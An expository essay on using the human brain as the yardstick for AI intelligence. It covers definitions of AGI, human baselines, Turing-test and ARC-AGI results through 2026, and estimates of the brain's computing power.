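# The human brain as the benchmark for intelligence, and its evolution compared with the progress of AI

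## What it means to measure intelligence against the human brain

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things people do by thinking. Since the field began in the 1950s, its researchers have judged those machines mostly against people. The goal is usually called "human-level" intelligence, and the human brain is the usual example of something that has reached it. The brain is a product of biological evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to *Homo sapiens*. We can therefore compare the brain with today's AI systems, and also compare its evolution with the much faster development of AI.

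General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including new ones. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive abilities. Exact definitions of AGI differ, which explains some of the disagreement about how close it is.

### Neurons, networks and natural selection

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells and, if their combined effect is strong enough, fires a brief electrical pulse along a fibre. The pulse reaches other neurons at synapses, junctions where it usually releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. Experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others, which neuroscientists think is a large part of how animals learn. An adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, or roughly 1,000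 to 12,000 per neuron. It runs on about 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb. Much of what people mean by thinking depends on the cortex, the outer layer of the forebrain in mammals.

An artificial neural network is a computer program that loosely copies this arrangement. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a number calculated from the sum. During training, a program sets the weights by running examples through the network, measuring the error in the output, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating the process many times. Researchers count computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. A machine's speed is its number of FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Estimating the brain's speed in FLOP/s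 requires further assumptions.

The first brains came from natural selection rather than training. Natural selection operates wherever individuals differ (variation), offspring tend to resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants leave more surviving offspring than others (differential survival). Under those conditions, helpful variants become more common over the generations without any foresight. Intelligence can increase an animal's energy needs and delay its maturity, as Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), so it spreads only where its benefits outweigh such drawbacks.

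### Why people serve as the yardstick

Researchers have several separate reasons for measuring AI against people, and it is possible to accept one and reject another.

The plainest reason to measure intelligence against the human brain is that there are few other examples to use. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls humans "the only existing example of general intelligence", which is a little strong given what other animals can do. Crows seem to solve problems about as well as chimpanzees do, and chimpanzees make foraging tools by successive improvements, sometimes finishing the tool before they use it. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) concludes from evidence of this kind that human intelligence does not differ in quality from that of many other animals, complex language aside. But no other animal does science, and people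 who disagree about whether crows have general intelligence agree that humans do. It is therefore safer to call humans the only agreed example of *high* general intelligence.

The brain is also a physical object, so matter can do whatever the brain does. This is the starting point of an argument that machines can do it too.

The human brain is also a convenient benchmark because tests for people already exist. Psychologists have been building them since 1905, when Alfred Binet in France put together 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and naming parts of the body, and scored each child against others of the same age, as Legg and Hutter (2007) recount in *Universal Intelligence*. Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. But the same score can support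 different conclusions about a person and a program, as Chollet (2019) explains with chess in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability that would be useful for much else, whereas a chess program may have no such ability.

Finally, people do the world's work, and a machine that could replace them would change economies and armies whatever psychologists thought of its mind. Contracts already depend on the comparison. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The agreement that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft revised in October 2025 gave Microsoft first use of OpenAI's technology in products until OpenAI declares AGI, and required an expert panel to verify the declaration, according to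 Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025).

### From Turing's test to AGI

In 1950, the British computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed a test that compares a machine with a person. A judge exchanges typed messages with both, without seeing them, and has to say which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell. Chollet thinks Turing meant the test as a device in a philosophical argument, and that later researchers were wrong to treat it as a measure of intelligence because it relies on judges who have no clear definition of intelligence themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the test in 2025, but the result received little attention.

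In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, described AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. Programs later beat people at such tasks one at a time, such as chess in 1997 and Go about twenty years later, but each program could do little else. People therefore needed a separate term for intelligence across a wide range of tasks.

In his 1997 paper on future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, the physicist Mark Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean machines that match or exceed the brain's complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for a human mind in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. He cared whether machines could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle, and did not require them to be conscious or to resemble the brain inside.

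In 2001 Shane Legg, who had not heard of Gubrud's paper, came up with the same term for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote. Goertzel's book defines the term without reference to humans, as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created.

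Current definitions again compare AI with people, but not always with the same people. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, not the pooled knowledge of all such adults. They separate this "human-level" AI from "economy-level" AI, which would depend on valuable professional know-how. Burnell and colleagues list ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose comparing each AI system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. In conversation, people might use "human-level" for a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties or for one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of paid work, so a system could meet its definition while failing a simple memory test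 that nearly every adult passes.

### The existence-proof argument

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) argues from evolution that people should be confident of building intelligence. He observes that intelligence has evolved more than once: octopuses and vertebrates both have large brains and eyes that form images, yet their last common ancestor was something like a hydra with a primitive nerve net. Evolution produced intelligence much as engineers work, by trying many possibilities, keeping the best and assembling larger parts from smaller ones. Moravec also draws a comparison with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and within a few decades of the first successes aircraft had far surpassed them.

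A later version of the essay, Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), links the two halves with the premise that nobody should expect to find in nature a device too difficult for human technology to design. So anything that evolved cannot be impossibly hard to design.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more formal shape. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reasons as follows, with "AI" meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human:

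1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, then people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are things that stop intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to try. Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution had no forethought, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to create intelligence much faster. The words about mechanism and miracles make disagreement explicit, because anyone who thinks that evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck has to deny the first premise.

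The existence of brains shows that intelligence is physically possible, but not when people could build it. The claim that they can do so before long depends on a further inference, which Shulman and Bostrom break into smaller steps. Two of these need support of their own: that human intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce, and that what is not very hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. They also distinguish the general claim about difficulty from a more literal plan, in which engineers rerun evolution on fast computers. Whether the history of a single planet can support any of these claims is a separate question.

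### Definitions that leave people out

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence with no reference to humans. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would suit a dog, a fly or a chatbot as well as a person. They collected psychologists' definitions and reduced them to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they wrote it as a formula:

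Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives signals and responds to them.
- μ is an environment: a game, a puzzle or a whole world that sends the agent observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out a total reward above 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
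- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) converts that length into a weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.
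- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Shown the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, most people continue with 10. A polynomial can fit the same four numbers and continue with 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter infer that using the razor is part of being intelligent. Their formula gives sensible results in easy cases. For example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment with a small weight, and it is useless in the others.

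*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), however, rejects the razor as a motivation for the definition, and without it the weights need another justification. The definition is also hard to apply because, as Legg and Hutter concede, no program can compute K in general. Researchers can only approximate it, so they cannot compare a person's exact Υ with a machine's.

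Chollet objects to measuring performance at all. He argues that with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can reach any level of skill at a known task, so that skill is little evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills over some range of tasks, adjusted for how much each task differs from what the system has already met. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this as a fraction, the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge of chess and reach the same standard at the same speed, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million. A tournament would rank them equal, but by this definition the first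 is far more intelligent.

Learning efficiency may be only part of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts it as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet's definition also only partly replaces the human benchmark, because someone still has to choose the range of tasks.

### The charge of anthropocentrism

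Measuring intelligence against people can be anthropocentric, mistaking human peculiarities for intelligence itself. Animal research has a similar problem. Rats learn some relationships much more readily by smell than through their other senses, so an experimenter who relies on sight may underrate them. Legg and Hutter note that an IQ score ranks a person within a group of people, which makes it an awkward scale for machines that could differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. Pothos and Widdows trace part of the bias to a long Western tradition, from Aristotle through Christian theology, of setting humans apart by their command of words and reason. Intelligence testing developed within that tradition and adopted its preference for written answers.

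Chollet grants much of this. He observes that people readily see intelligence in tool use, which looks human, but seldom in an octopus's camouflage, which is complex and adaptable but does not look human. He still defends the human yardstick, starting with the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that any two optimization methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with every problem weighted equally. Methods can therefore be ranked only after someone decides which problems matter. This alone does not defeat Legg and Hutter, who make that decision by giving simple environments more weight. Chollet's practical argument is stronger. He argues that, for now, researchers can meaningfully approach and assess only the range of tasks that matter to humans, and that people would not recognise a system as intelligent if its abilities had no overlap with their own.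 He concludes that "an anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary."

A list of faculties drawn from human psychology will miss any cognitive processes that AI systems have and humans lack. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to have such processes.

### Example, standard and upper limit

Discussions of "human-level" AI often confuse three claims about the brain. The first is that the brain is an example of general intelligence. Hardly anyone disputes this, and the existence-proof argument needs only this claim. The second is that the brain is the right standard for measuring intelligence. This standard is a choice, which can be good for predicting what happens to jobs but poor for studying octopuses. The third is that the brain marks an upper limit on intelligence, which is a factual claim that the other two don't support.

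Few of the people who measure intelligence against the human brain think it is the upper limit. Chalmers considers the possibility that humans are already as intelligent as any system could be, or are at a local peak with no easy path to anything higher, and finds neither very plausible. Moravec presumes that physics allows equivalents of human beings that are vastly smaller and more efficient, which evolution on Earth has not had the time and space to find. Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, expected AI to bypass human equivalence, since a machine that reasoned like a person would also calculate instantly, never tire and make copies of itself that didn't need twenty years of schooling. Shulman and Bostrom also think a uniformly human-level machine is unlikely, except perhaps as a close emulation of a brain, because software already exceeds people in many fields.

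On some tasks, the human level is not high. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, which is similar to everyday navigation. But Chollet reports that when people try to find the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

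## Tests that score AI systems against people

A tester needs a human baseline to say that an AI system performs at human level. This baseline is the scores of a defined group of people on the same test. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. The tester also has to decide how to combine scores from different tasks. Any of these choices can change whether the same system counts as human-level.

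### Building a human baseline

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games that come without instructions, has one of the best-documented human baselines. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation brought 458 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid each person about $130, plus $5 for every game they solved. Players had one attempt at each game. Like the AI systems, they knew which actions were available, and nobody mentioned AI testing to them.

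The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games because at least two people solved each one, but most individuals can't solve them all. The foundation published every attempt at 25 of the games, and people succeeded in 145 of those 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one game solved it, while only two of fourteen solved another. The foundation also dropped or revised games that people found too hard, so the test contains only problems that some people can solve.

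The ARC-AGI-3 score depends both on whether a player finishes a game and on how many actions the player uses on each level compared with a human reference number. At first the reference was the second-best human player's count. The foundation later switched to the median player's count, because on at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the best possible count out of reach. An AI system that needs as many actions as the median player now gets full marks for the level.

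### The Turing test

Some tests use people as judges. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the judges found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the real people.

That figure is for GPT-4.5 with instructions to play a particular kind of person. Without them, judges picked it as the human 36% of the time. The underlying model was the same, so the instructions alone determined whether it passed. To pass, a machine also has to hide abilities that people lack, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers instantly.

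### Ten abilities from human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to cover the whole range of human cognition with their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built that theory with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The group gives each ability 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. It published scores for two OpenAI models in October 2025:

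| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

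The zero for memory storage is the most striking result. People do these tasks every day, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday, the plot of a film they saw last weekend or an address they heard this morning. Neither model could retain new information from one conversation to the next. GPT-5 also scored zero on adaptation, a part of on-the-spot reasoning in which the player sorts cards by a hidden rule and is told only whether each choice was right.

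Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model's strengths can hide such gaps. A model that can hold a very long text in its working memory can reread an entire project at every step, which looks like remembering it. They call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last days or weeks. Someone who only wants the work done might not care how the system does it.

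The battery's examples are all in English. Human graders decide whether a system has mastered each task, so two graders could reach different totals. A person would have to be unusually accomplished to score the full 100 points, since few graduates have mastered everything from calculus to musical rhythm.

The scores are also dated. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' results page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI had released several stronger models since. The 57% score is evidence about the systems of 2025 and should not be used to measure the gap that remains.

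### What an average hides

The total of 57 is an arithmetic mean. Converting each of GPT-5's scores to a percentage gives

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57

and the zero costs the system no more than any other ten lost points. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets a strength make up for a missing ability. A geometric mean doesn't allow that. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero.

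The choice of average can determine whether the same improvement looks like slight progress or a breakthrough. Suppose a new model stores memories at 30% of the human standard and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54.

Both are special cases of a general formula, in which s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

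With p = 1, the generalized mean is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, where weak scores lower the result even more. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, and gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

To avoid multiplying by zero, Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth of the human standard, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. But that floor isn't based on a measurement, and raising it to one thousandth would raise the mean to about 31%. Fourati also argues that 24% is realistic because it is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by accident.

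A more basic problem with the geometric mean is that a single score near zero pulls the total close to zero. A blind adult would score close to zero on visual processing, and so would be rated as having almost no general intelligence, which is absurd. Whether a missing ability is disabling depends on which ability it is and what can stand in for it, and no averaging formula includes that information. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their total could mislead, for example when a system scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

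### Google DeepMind's percentile profiles

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a procedure that would score an AI system separately on ten faculties instead of giving it a single total. Testers would give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

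Most of the rules for these tests are meant to keep the comparison fair. The tasks should stay unpublished, because if the answers were in a system's training data, repeating them shows little about its ability. An outside party should audit the tasks and results. People and machines should get the same instructions, answer format and tools. If a system can search the web during a history quiz, for example, the quiz no longer measures its memory.

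The proposed sample of adults who have finished secondary school sets a lower standard than the well-educated adult of Hendrycks and colleagues, but a higher one than a sample of all adults would. Changing the comparison group could raise or lower an AI system's percentile even if the system itself stayed the same.

A system that scores above the median on all ten faculties would be much better than an average person. Only half the sample beats the median on any one faculty, so at most half can beat it on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would do so. People who are good at one faculty tend to be good at others, so the true share lies between one in 1,024 and one half.

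The paper profiles three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues report no results for real systems, and they think existing tests are not good enough to provide them. The gaps in testing are largest for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowledge of one's own thinking.

### ARC-AGI and the problem of new tasks

Chollet defines intelligence as learning efficiency, and he created the ARC-AGI tests to measure it. In the first version, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about five minutes each. The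 foundation tested them on more than 400 untrained participants.

The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% in the results of 4 December 2026, and that three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

Practice may explain part of the improvement. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions, until little in the real test is new. ARC puzzles are stored as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used this colour code in its reasoning although the foundation's instructions mentioned neither the code nor the test, so the model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training.

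ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder by replacing the grids with games. At each turn the player sees a picture of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action. The player has to experiment to learn what the actions do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. They kept every game short enough for a person to finish in about 20 minutes.

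AI systems did terribly at first. At the launch the best score was 0.51%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models that came out soon after. By July the best was 7.78%, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues note in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Then scores rose very quickly:

| 2026 | System | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
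|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

On ARC-AGI-3, a score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the median human player. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

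The gap between the last two columns comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other kind, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Constantin (2026) is headlined *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

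The better model must also account for a good part of the jump to 99.9%. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in a July test. Sol's official scores were 7.78% on the unpublished games and 13.33% on the public ones, and tripling either still leaves it below 50%.

The second column looks like the fairer comparison with people, because its harness mostly lets the model remember what it was thinking a moment ago, as the human players could. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting a model with the gains from a harness to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator, but that comparison seems to fit a memory aid less well. The standard set-up is still useful for comparing companies' models with each other, because it treats them all alike.

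Other set-ups are harder to defend as comparisons with people. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games with a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them. When their first model scored below 80 on a game, they ran a second model and kept the better result, whereas the people in San Francisco got a single attempt.

### The jagged profile and the proofs of 2026

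An AI system has what researchers call a jagged profile when some of its abilities are far above human level and others are below it. GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case. By July 2026 it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s, yet OpenAI was puzzled to see it do badly at simple two-dimensional puzzle games. Missing test settings partly explained the poor results, so some apparent gaps in a system's abilities can come from faults in how people tested it.

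*ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models do well when they already know enough about a subject and there is an exact way to check answers. Developers can then train a model on its own successful attempts. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions well, but much of ordinary life does not. The paper also says that human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge of a subject, which seems too strong, since people also reason much better about things they know.

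In autumn 2026, AI mathematics went beyond what a human baseline can measure. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. Faisal also lists an OpenAI proof about the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it.

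A percentile is useless here because nobody had managed these proofs before. For the same reason, the systems could not have memorised them, which is the main worry about ordinary tests. But the results don't show breadth, because they are the best results from problems that researchers chose, whereas a test for people samples many abilities and counts failures too. At least one of the results also came from a person and a machine working together.

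### Do AI scores share a general factor?

Another way to ask whether AI systems have general intelligence starts from the term's original meaning in psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying quantity, g, to explain this. Psychologists still find the pattern, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences between people across a set of tests.

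In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) ran the same kind of analysis on language models, treating each as a test-taker. The core data were 19 models' scores on five tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. After rescaling so that each test contributed equally to the total variation, the first factor captured 90% of it. An earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found 66%. On this definition, AI systems have more general intelligence than people, in the sense that one number predicts their scores better.

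The general factor in the models' scores is much less impressive than it sounds, because the models came out over several years and nearly everything improved in that time. A psychologist who tested children aged four to sixteen as one group would also find a very large general factor, because the older children would do better on every test. Krakauer acknowledges this problem and adds that the models learned from overlapping text and that companies aim their training at well-known tests.

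Splitting the models by period reduces the effect of age. On four of the tests, the first factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that newer models have begun to specialise, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others at broad recall. But the last group has only four models, and he says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

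A strong general factor is also compatible with a jagged profile of abilities. Factor analysis detects only differences between systems, so it misses an ability that every system lacks. If all 19 models had scored zero on a test of remembering yesterday's conversation, adding that test would not have changed the 90% figure.

### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. They cited the range of things current systems can do, including passing the Turing test. They also argued that critics demand more of machines than of people, since we call humans generally intelligent even though no one is an expert in everything or free of mistakes.

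This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a system because of a few silly errors. It is weaker against the objection about memory, because a person who couldn't form new memories would need constant help in daily life, however much they knew. But the scores behind that objection date from 2025 and may not hold for the systems of late 2026.

*ARC-AGI-3*, which appeared two months after the *Nature* article, took the opposite view. It argued that even the latest reasoning models fell short of AGI because they coped badly with unfamiliar domains, and that machines that could adapt highly efficiently were still a long way off. Its strongest evidence was that people could solve all the games while AI systems scored below 1%. Five months later, GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the median player on nearly every level. The games are a narrow sample of new situations, but the paper's objection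 is now much weaker.

Aguilera Briones examined a simplified version of the claim that AGI has arrived, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and sorted definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement. The claim was supported only under definitions based on task performance. It was not supported under those based on a psychological profile or on efficient learning, and it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The sorting and scoring are one person's judgement, and the conclusion about efficient learning would need rechecking against the 2026 ARC-AGI results. Aguilera Briones predicts that better AI alone will not end the dispute, because the two sides value different things.

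ARC Prize's plans fit that prediction. The foundation says its tests measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so it has to write a new test whenever AI systems master the old one. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that the new tasks will require new ideas. Many people would struggle with such tasks too, so the human baseline will need as much scrutiny as the AI scores.

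## Estimates of the brain's computing power

Some researchers compare people and AI systems by their hardware instead of their test scores, estimating how fast a computer would have to be to match a human brain. They can then ask whether existing computers are fast enough for human-level AI, even if nobody knows how to program it.

The philosopher Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to produce an influential estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform any task a brain can, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are personal judgements, and Carlsmith warns that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures.

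### Why the brain has no single FLOP/s figure

The brain has no floating-point operations (FLOP) to count, because neurons exchange pulses and chemicals rather than multiplying pairs of numbers. "The FLOP/s of the brain" is therefore not a property like weight, though people sometimes quote it as if it were.

A shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), illustrates the difficulty with an analogy to bridge building. Suppose a builder wants to know whether she has enough bricks to build a bridge across a river. If a brick bridge already stands nearby, she can count its bricks. If it has 100,000, she knows that many is enough, though a better design might need far fewer. If the existing bridge is steel, she has to work out how many bricks would do the same job. And if someone asks how many bricks the steel bridge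 is "equivalent" to, she can't answer until they explain what the bricks are supposed to match.

Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks by some method. This differs from the minimum needed for those tasks, and from the amount needed for brain emulation, which aims to reproduce a brain's internal workings at a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls the hardware requirements for emulation "radically uncertain" and cites a 2008 roadmap whose figures range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on how much biology the copy has to include.

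### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's own mechanisms. He assumes that a process inside a cell matters to thinking only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The total has three parts:

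FLOP/s for ordinary signalling + FLOP/s for learning + FLOP/s for other kinds of signal

Ordinary signalling consists of electrical pulses, or spikes, arriving at synapses. To estimate its cost, multiply the number of synapses by the number of spikes each one receives per second, and then by the FLOP needed to model each arrival:

- Low end: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
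- High end: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

Multiplying the number of synapses in the brain by the average firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second. Modelling each arrival is estimated to take 1 to 100 FLOP. One FLOP is enough for a very simple model, in which each spike changes the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, and 100 leaves room for complications. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale is about 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per arrival, which gives a total of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second.

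Determining whether each neuron fires also takes computation. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for about 10^11 neurons again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Adding this to the earlier equal estimate only doubles the total, which hardly matters when the range spans a factor of 10,000.

The computing power needed for learning is less certain. Carlsmith thinks it plausibly fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow and a model wouldn't need to update them often. The brain also uses chemicals that spread through tissue and signals from cells that aren't neurons. Even if these matter, he doubts that they would add much to the total, because they tend to be slower, less precisely aimed or rarer than spikes.

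### Working from the retina and the visual cortex

The functional method starts from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales up to the whole brain. An obvious candidate is the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10^9 calculations per second, assuming that job is to detect edges and motion. But the retina can also anticipate movement and adapt to changes in lighting, for example. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

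The whole brain is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times bigger than the retina, depending on whether size is measured by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina by this range gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, and scaling up the neural network figures gives 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith treats the higher range as only weak evidence that his own is too low, because nobody has shown that the networks need all the computation they use.

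Another estimate starts from the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people recognise around ten pictures a second, so matching that pace takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. If truly human-level recognition took 100 times as much, it would need 10^12 FLOP/s. If it also occupied 1% of the visual cortex, which holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, it would use between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain then gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. But Carlsmith admits that the 100 and the 1% are "very made-up", and other reasonable guesses give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

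### Limits from energy and communication

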